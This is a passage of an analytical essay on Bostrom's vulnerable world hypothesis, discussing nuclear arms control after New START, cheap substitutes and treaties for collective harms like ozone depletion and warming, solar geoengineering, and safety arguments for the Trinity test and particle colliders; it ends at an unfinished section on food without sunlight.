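New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so verification ended well before the limits did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported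 informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no talks on reducing weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

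China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Kommersant's *Три в уме* gives estimates of 620 usable warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. Equal limits would require either China to build many more warheads or the United States and Russia to cut their forces to about a sixth and a seventh of their present size, respectively. Cuts that deep would revive Schelling's worry about low limits, unless the remaining weapons were very well hidden.

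A treaty that only counted warheads would miss much of the new danger. An adequate one would also have to limit missile defenses, as the 1972 treaty did, and protect the means of retaliation. Governments are unlikely to give up sensors and precise conventional weapons, but they could agree to keep attack submarines out of certain waters and not to interfere with each other's warning satellites and command networks. Some of these promises would be much easier to check than others. A government could watch its own satellites for interference but might never discover an intruder in its command network.

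Inspectors of nuclear forces also have to confirm how many weapons exist without revealing where the hidden ones are. An AI agreement would instead have to let rivals see each other's projects, because stability under MAIM depends on it. Governments would have to agree on something to measure, perhaps the computing power used in training. They would also have to admit inspectors to large data centers and find a way to detect undeclared ones. They have barely started on this; after Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good.

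## Can technology answer harms that millions of people cause together?

In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), the ordinary choices of a great many people together cause devastation that none of them could cause or prevent alone, so there is no attack to intercept. But people who act for money or convenience, unlike someone who wants to destroy a city, will usually accept a harmless way of getting the same thing.

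### How small a gain is enough

Bostrom imagines an action that almost anyone could take and that would save each person who took it a fraction X of their annual income. If half of humanity took it, civilization would collapse. At X = 0 hardly anyone would take it, but the temptation grows with X.

Self-interest does almost nothing to hold people back. Suppose devastation would cost each of eight billion people the equivalent of 30 years' income, and four billion acts contribute equally to it. Each act then costs humanity 60 years of one person's income, but costs the person who commits it about a quarter of a second's income. If X is 1 percent, the same act saves that person more than three and a half days' income.

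That leaves conscience and law. Bostrom thinks half of humanity might give in at an X below 1 percent, citing how little most people give to global charity. He adds that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good, which would raise the figure. Charity is a rough guide, but the figure would have to be many times higher to change the argument much.

Suppose people became twice as altruistic, so that it took an X of 2 percent instead of 1 to tempt half of them. This would save civilization only if the real X were between 1 and 2 percent. If X could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, with each tenfold range equally likely, the doubling would have about a 15 percent chance of helping. Lowering X is more promising.

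### A cheaper substitute

X is the extra cost of the harmless option as a share of income. If X is negative, the harmless option is cheaper, and even a completely selfish person will choose it.

Solar power in 2024 was on average 41 percent cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). Solar cost $43 per megawatt-hour that year, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, so the fossil alternative cost about $73. The agency's 2026 figures, reported in Zawya's *$480bln fossil-fuel costs avoided by renewable energy boom in 2025* (2026), put solar at $44 in 2025, 89 percent below its 2010 cost, which implies about $400 in 2010.

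Suppose a household has an income of $25,000 and uses five megawatt-hours a year, and the price of fossil power stays at $73 per megawatt-hour. X is the amount the household saves by choosing fossil power.

| Alternative to fossil power | Cost per megawatt-hour | X |
|---|---|---|
| Average solar, 2010 | $400 | 6.5% |
| Average solar, 2025 | $44 | −0.6% |
| Solar with batteries at a good site, 2025 | $85 | 0.2% |
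| Solar in Central America and the Caribbean, 2025 | $95 | 0.4% |

In 2010 the financial incentive to choose fossil power over solar was several times larger than Bostrom thinks necessary for this kind of harm. By 2025 the average new solar plant was cheaper than fossil power, at least while the sun shines. The third row compares solar more fairly with a fossil plant that runs at night. It uses the agency's estimate, reported in Business Standard's *India among lowest-cost solar markets, beats China on PV power cost*, that solar with enough batteries for 95 percent reliability costs under $85 at high-quality sites.

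The table favors solar because it compares only new plants. The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid to build it, so only fuel and upkeep remain. If those cost $30 per megawatt-hour, replacing the plant with average solar would still cost the household about 0.3 percent of its income. Cheap solar therefore stops people from building new fossil plants well before it closes the old ones.

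A substitute makes the politics easier even if it stays slightly more expensive. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon tax of $12 a tonne would close the gap in the third row. In 2010, closing the gap would have taken a tax of more than $300 a tonne.

Governments did much to bring down the price of solar power. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to producers of solar electricity, which created a large market, and China later built solar panel factories on an enormous scale. Cutting emissions enough requires most large emitters to take part, but a few countries can pay to develop a substitute for fossil fuels, which everyone can then buy.

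### What the ozone treaty did

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. No single spray can had a measurable effect on the atmosphere, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

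CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to pumps or to other propellants that were often cheaper. There was no equally cheap replacement for the CFCs used in refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because, without a rule, nobody had a reason to buy a more expensive gas.

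British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a nearly complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund. Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

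Once the rules were certain, chemical companies brought new refrigerants to market within a few years, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The treaty created demand for substitutes, which then made it cheap enough for governments to tighten the treaty. The decade before 1987 suggests that the market alone would not have produced these substitutes. The treaty worked less well where substitutes were poor. Governments kept granting exemptions for methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil, for about a decade after the 2005 phase-out deadline for industrial countries.

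Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modeled a world in which CFC use had instead grown by 3 percent a year. By 2065, the modeled world had lost about two thirds of its ozone. It is hard to say whether that loss would have met Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it is the closest thing to a Type-2b disaster that people have clearly averted. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

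Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than most. A small number of companies made the gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States acted alone, it would gain about $1.4 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, so the country had little reason to wait for others. But many of the substitute refrigerants are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce in a further amendment in 2016.

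### Warming in 2026

Fossil fuels are far more important to the economy than CFCs ever were, and replacing them is taking much longer. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest report, summarized in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fulfill their pledges and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4°C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. It has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

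Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall 0.4 percent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Most of the drop comes from oil, whose price and supply the Iran conflict has disrupted. The drop is uncertain, as the projected range runs from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, according to Libnanews' *Global CO2 emissions* (2026). Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

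Substitutes for fossil fuels are slowing the growth in carbon dioxide emissions but have not yet reversed it. Libnanews describes a study led by the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré that compares actual emissions with what they would be if fossil equipment did the same work. By that comparison, solar and wind power avoid 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, and electric vehicles only 0.24 billion. In the study's scenarios to 2028, these technologies offset 64 to 79 percent of the growth in emissions from everything else. They would have to offset more than 100 percent for emissions to fall for good.

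Falling prices may help less than they have so far. Battery packs cost 92 percent less than in 2010, but their price rose 5 percent in 2026 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That was only the second yearly increase on record. Zawya reports that investment in clean-technology factories halved between 2023 and the end of 2025, and that component prices are rising.

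Warming of this size probably falls short of Bostrom's threshold. *Climate Change & Longtermism* finds that almost all climate-economy models show average living standards above today's on plausible levels of warming, although many poor countries may end up worse off. Kemp (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, answers that many ecological threats look worse as scientists learn more. He stresses tipping points and unlikely but extreme outcomes, which economic models handle badly. His objection is a good reason to doubt the models' precision, but it does not show that devastation is likely at 2.8°C.

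Actual climate change is therefore a mild test of whether technology can answer such harms. Bostrom's 20-degree counterfactual assumes a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. If the climate were five times as sensitive, the emissions that have warmed the world by 1.4°C would already have warmed it by about 7°C, and solar power would have become cheap too late to prevent that. People would presumably have noticed the warming sooner and tried harder to stop it, but inventors would have had decades less time.

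### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would block some of the warming directly. In the best-studied method, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide about 20 kilometers up, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally, cooling the planet by roughly half a degree for about a year.

Geoengineering by aircraft looks very cheap. Wake Smith, who studies its economics, estimated in 2020 that it would cost around $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. At that rate, reducing warming from 2.8°C to 1.5°C would cost about $23 billion a year, or some 0.02 percent of world output. Bostrom suggests that a scenario in which warming threatens civilization may have to assume that geoengineering is infeasible.

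The droplets would only hide the warming. They fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. They would also alter rainfall and slow the recovery of the ozone layer, and they would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. If the flights stopped suddenly, most of the hidden 1.3°C would return within a decade or two, several times faster than the world is warming now.

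In the 20-degree world, aircraft would have to offset 17°C to keep warming at 3°C, if that were possible at all. A war or pandemic that grounded them would then cause a second disaster, rapid warming, a combination Seth Baum and colleagues have called a "double catastrophe". Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden stop is easier to prevent than people assume, because the droplets linger for months and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready. Their argument is persuasive for a small amount of cooling in a functioning world, but much less so for 17°C of cooling after a nuclear war.

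The low price also means that one state could act alone. Smith estimates that half a degree of cooling would cost $9 billion a year, and about thirty countries spend more than that on their armed forces. The government that wanted the coolest climate could set the temperature for everyone, and a neighboring country whose rains failed the following year might blame the aircraft whether or not they were responsible. This situation would be closer to Type-2a, because the harm would come from a few strong states with reasons to act rather than from billions of small choices.

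Bostrom advises against developing any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals change the climate drastically. Sulfur would not let them do so, because it takes millions of tonnes. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons in Mexico without asking the government, but they carried far too little sulfur to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban on such releases in January 2023, a few weeks after the press reported the launch.

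### Why watching individuals adds little

Emissions build up slowly, so governments can fine polluters afterward, and a few who escape make little difference. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, by contrast, the police would have to stop almost every attacker in advance. Bostrom therefore thinks limiting emissions doesn't require surveillance of individuals. Governments can also tax fuel at the mine, refinery or port, where there are far fewer people to check.

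The worst known violation of the ozone treaty shows that enforcing it requires little personal information. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned gas, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the new pollution to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

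Surveillance could matter for a Type-2b danger that is harder to see, such as Bostrom's "runaway mob", which keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join. Each person is safer joining, and by the time the mob is obvious, it may be too strong for the police. Bostrom speculates that some new financial mechanism could make criminal organizations grow in a similar way.

### When states still have to agree

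Perfect enforcement at home does not help if too few governments adopt the rule. Where there is no affordable substitute, as with much of aviation, cement and cattle farming, a government compares the full cost of a cut with its own small share of the benefit. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, a country that would suffer a tenth of that damage spends $50 to save itself $20, so it will wait for others to act. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and NDTV reports that its emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. Bostrom points out that an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part, though he does not judge whether creating one would be wise overall. The Montreal Protocol used trade rules as a milder way to get states to do their part.

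Delayed harm creates a different problem, because nobody looks for a substitute until they know they need one. Bostrom imagines CFCs that were far more useful to industry and had a severe, delayed effect on the climate. If use of such a gas doubled every 20 years and the damage appeared 40 years after release, then by the time harm was first visible, the accumulated amount would be four times what had caused it. To prevent this, governments would have to agree to restrict the gas based on a scientific forecast, as they partly did to protect the ozone layer.

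Substitutes also don't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. Returning to 1.5°C this century would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of it, according to Mail & Guardian, and no household saves money by removing it. Excluding tree planting and similar methods, removal now offsets less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to Global Carbon Budget. Governments would have to pay for the rest and agree on who pays how much.

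Finally, a good substitute can be worthless when the harm depends on a threshold. Suppose a new product is cheaper than the harmful act for 45 percent of humanity, while everyone else still gains 2 percent of income from the act. If damage were proportional to the number of people acting, the product would prevent nearly half of it. In Bostrom's example, the remaining 55 percent would be enough to cross the threshold, and civilization would fall.

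Governments that together ruled a little over 5 percent of humanity could prevent the disaster by banning the technology, though each would prefer that another did so. If they knew the exact threshold for disaster, they might cooperate, since any government that dropped out would bring it on. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in an experiment published in 2012, in which groups of ten players could pay into a common pool to avoid a large loss. Most groups paid enough when they knew the exact amount needed, but almost all fell short when they knew only the range in which it lay.

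## What protects against a danger that nobody has noticed?

Manufacturers used CFCs for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they destroyed ozone, and governments still had time to act because the damage built up slowly. In a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), people might learn of the danger only when the accident happened. Bostrom thinks this risk is usually negligible but could be significant when a technology creates unprecedented conditions. The first nuclear explosion created such conditions, and some of the scientists who built the bomb checked beforehand whether it could end the world.

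### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic bomb would produce temperatures like those at the center of the sun, where light nuclei fuse and release energy. He wondered whether nuclei in the air or the sea might fuse too, with each reaction releasing enough heat to start more. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theorists, later said they had found ignition "incredibly impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

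Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first test. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and has less stable nuclei than oxygen. A reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain per second is

½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV.

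Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and v is the average speed at which they approach each other. The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice. The last number is the energy of one reaction in MeV (millions of electron volts), a unit physicists also use for very high temperatures.

Hot nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, which give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is nearly transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

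The three physicists exaggerated the danger on purpose. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide, and that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or over a hundred billion degrees. At 10 MeV, their formula gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus and a loss of at least 2 million. Later measurements suggest the true target area is at most half what they assumed, which would at least double the safety factor.

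A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fast particles from each reaction travel about 57 meters before they give up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of nearly 1,000 tonnes of plutonium. In the first test, Trinity, about one kilogram fissioned. The physicists also estimated that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about a hundred million. In a fireball large enough to stop the fast particles, the electrons would lose extra energy by colliding with the radiation.

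Even so, the physicists ended the report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made "further work on the subject highly desirable". They added that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Even if the oceans contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest one ever exploded.

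### Where "three in a million" comes from

Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to the passage that Inside Science quotes from her 1959 magazine article, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the most risk he would accept, although many retellings of the story claim that the scientists calculated a chance slightly below that. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.

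Some later accounts misreport the number. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the actual probability. The journalist Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* correctly treats it as Compton's limit.

There is good reason to doubt that anyone calculated a probability. LA-602 contains none. It compares energy gained with energy lost, which can show that a reaction dies out but cannot by itself produce a chance of three in a million. Bethe answered Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Soon after the war, he had told a Senate committee more cautiously that it seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Bethe (1946) also called the public's concern "very well taken". The cautious view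 was probably more accurate at the time, because the physicists had strong grounds for thinking ignition impossible but no numerical estimate of the chance that they were wrong.

### A calculation that was wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would add to the yield, but lithium-7 added even more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

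Bostrom considers it lucky that the experts made their mistake in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. He imagines a history, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo," in which the air could burn and the physicists missed this as easily as they missed lithium-7.

Castle Bravo was 2.5 times as powerful as its designers expected. If Konopinski and his colleagues had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor, their safety factor would have been about 0.64 instead of 1.6, and air at 10 MeV could have burned. No bomb could have heated the air that much, so this error alone would not have ignited the atmosphere.

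The two calculations also had different purposes. The bomb's designers wanted the most accurate prediction, while the ignition physicists wanted an upper limit and chose values that overstated the danger. But overstating the danger protects only against errors in the numbers for reactions that somebody has considered. The designers of Castle Bravo had left a reaction out, and extra caution about lithium-6 would not have revealed it.

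### The chance that the argument is flawed

The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the case in which the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported one.

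A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all scrutinized papers as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. The mistake can be in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. It can be in the model, as with lithium-7. Or the underlying theory can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. If the theory, the model and the calculation each had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only a 97 percent chance of being right.

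The chance of catastrophe given that the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. The table varies this number and keeps the other two from the example.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 16 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

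A flawed argument for safety doesn't make the world dangerous, so the right row depends on how plausible the catastrophe was to begin with. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil in a similar way. Nobody can describe a plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more suspicious than holding on to it. A nuclear fireball is different because somebody had described how it might.

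They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that it was wrong and the reported one in a billion was right, the estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

These numbers justify careful checking, but they give the vulnerable world hypothesis little support. If every novel experiment carried a one in a million risk of disaster, people could run about 700,000 of them before the chance of at least one disaster reached 50%. A Type-0 danger would make the hypothesis true only if some technology that people will eventually reach is nearly certain to cause devastation and they don't notice the danger in time.

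### Particle colliders

Critics raised similar fears about two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva. One fear was that a collision would produce a strangelet, a small clump of strange matter. It could consume the Earth only if it were more stable than ordinary matter, negatively charged and quick to react with the nuclei it met. Another fear was that a microscopic black hole would form and grow. The third was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, so a collision could set off a bubble of more stable space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

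The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than a collider can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon should have been destroyed by now. This argument is valuable because physicists' models of strange matter disagree widely, and it does not depend on any of them being right.

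One weakness in the cosmic-ray argument is speed. A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and has little time to react. When two beams meet head-on, the products can be nearly stationary. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in newly forming stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen. Dar and colleagues put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, far higher than the estimated risk.

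The other weakness is that every observer would find their own planet intact, even in a universe where planets were often destroyed. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years on a safety assessment that did not account for it. They corrected for it using the date of the Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything had destroyed their surroundings, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

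The flaw was real, but the experiments looked no more dangerous once the two had corrected it. One case is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that catastrophe is very likely whenever a safety argument is flawed. The selection effect matters much less for black holes and strangelets than for a bubble of new vacuum, because astronomers could see that black holes or strangelets had consumed distant stars, while a bubble would reach them at the same moment as the light that showed it coming.

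In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that microscopic black holes made by the LHC would not endanger the Earth. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

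If each argument had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. They are probably not fully independent, because they share some physics. If the first had a 1 percent chance of failing, and each of the others had a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones had failed, all three would fail one time in 10,000.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, and objects that the chance of the number being wrong is far greater than the number itself. This agrees with the formula, which gives a total of one in a million for the example's one in a thousand figures, whether the reported risk is 10^-9 or 10^-40.

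In 2008 Ord and colleagues considered the safety case for the LHC incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no justification for assuming that. This seems too demanding, because even if the calculations about dense stars contained a mistake, the stars' survival would still be evidence against the danger. But Ord and colleagues were right that the safety report should have estimated its own reliability. The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without harm, though by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

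### Checking, testing and waiting

Independent review can greatly reduce the chance of a hidden flaw. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, and having the teams criticize each other's work over several rounds. This would also limit the bias of people who want a particular answer. Teller, for example, had raised the worry about ignition but was also the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

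Review can correct a wrong answer about a danger only after somebody has asked about it. One easy way to find questions to ask is to turn the cosmic-ray argument into a screening rule. If nature has already produced an experiment's conditions many times, the experiment needs little study. If it hasn't, people should search for ways the experiment could go wrong. The rule would have flagged the atomic bomb, mirror bacteria and CFCs, but it would also have flagged thousands of harmless synthetic chemicals, so it would only narrow the search.

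Testing in stages works when harm grows with scale. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a disaster for the people nearby, but physicists survived it and learned how lithium-7 behaves in a bomb. A chain reaction with a threshold gives no such warning, because a test just below the threshold looks much like a test far below it. People can still test the ingredients separately. For example, physicists can measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by firing them at each other in a laboratory, without heating the atmosphere.

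Delay gives people more time to find a mistake, which can take decades. Geneticists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than thirty years. If each year of scrutiny caught half of the remaining serious flaws, ten years would reduce the chance of a hidden one about a thousandfold. But waiting does little if nobody suspects a flaw and looks for it. Delay can also cause more deaths than it prevents. Delaying a treatment by ten years when it would save 10,000 people a year would lead to 100,000 deaths, compared with 8,000 expected deaths from a one in a million risk of killing everyone alive. Giving great weight to future generations could reverse this comparison. A general delay of new technology is therefore hard to justify, but postponing a physics experiment does much less harm.

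Refuges and food reserves could help after some accidents that nobody foresaw, but they would be useless if the accident destroyed the planet.

### Mapping technologies in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process. He would rather identify the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. To find them, he proposes a map of possible technologies, like the technology trees in strategy games, that would show which inventions depend on which others and where the dangers are.

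He compares despair at the size of the task to despair at a broken car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic has a rough mental map of what they do and which ones tend to fail. He argues that technology can be mapped in the same way because engineers develop every invention through steps they can explain in terms of existing inventions. He also points to exploratory engineering, the study of which devices known physics would allow, and to mathematical methods for ranking competing aerospace technologies on many criteria at once.

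Ćirković considers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex, and that an invention nobody predicted must have had only weak links to what people knew. He replies with a list of confident claims of impossibility that proved false, such as Orville Wright's statement that no airplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. He admits that such cases do not show that the problem can be solved, but he puts the burden of proof on the skeptic. If governments are going to rely on the map for safety, that burden seems to belong to the map's supporters. The comparison with a mechanic is also poor, because mechanics learn from thousands of earlier breakdowns which parts fail, and nobody has seen a black ball.

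Even a partial map could help with Type-1 and Type-2 dangers, where the harm often comes from what a technology is meant to do, as with laser enrichment. But a detailed list of easy ways to cause mass destruction would be as dangerous to publish as a list of the worst pathogens.

A map would help least with Type-0, because the people drawing it would have the same blind spots as the inventors. For example, a map drawn in 1953 would have shown a lithium bomb with a yield of about 6 megatons. A map could still guide the screening described above by showing which branches lead to conditions that have never occurred in nature. Ćirković's other proposal, to weaken totalitarianism, would do little about accidents because it is meant to reduce the number of people who want destruction.

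### When a rival is close behind

Review, testing and delay require people willing to stop. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and decided to press ahead with their own while they tried to quantify the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. If it had, the disaster would have been at least partly Type-2a.

Suppose two hostile projects are considering the same test, and there is a 1 percent chance that the laws of physics make it fatal to everyone. If one project cancels, the other still has a 90 percent chance of going ahead. Canceling therefore lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent and lets the rival get the weapon first. A government that would never accept a 1 percent risk of ending the world might accept an extra 0.1 percent to avoid losing a war. If both governments reason this way, the world faces the full 1 percent risk, which an agreement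 to wait would have avoided.

Rivals may also be wrong about the race. Germany had mostly given up trying to build a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science, and it surrendered two months before the Trinity test, but the American project continued. Hitler also seems to have disliked the risk of a runaway reaction. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. A shared fear like this could make an agreement easier to reach than most arms control agreements, because neither side gains from an accident that kills everyone.

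Secrecy makes the danger worse, because it keeps out people who might find a mistake. The LA-602 report and the Castle Bravo test were both secret. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worried that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea, and wrote to Bethe that to an outsider, the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Rival governments could share many of their safety calculations without revealing how their weapons work. The argument about nitrogen, for example, depends almost entirely on the properties of air.

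## How much would refuges and reserves save?

Preparations may still limit the damage from a catastrophe that nobody can prevent or block. They can aim to reduce deaths, keep civilization running, and prevent extinction. Keeping deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent requires 6.8 billion of the world's eight billion people to survive. A few tens of millions of survivors might keep modern industry going, and a few hundred might be enough to save the species.

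A refuge can therefore succeed completely even if the world is devastated. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, which top several rankings of island refuges, have about 33 million inhabitants combined. If all of them survived and everyone else died, 99.6 percent of humanity would be dead. Only measures on the scale of the world's food supply could keep deaths below the 15 percent threshold.

### Food without sunlight

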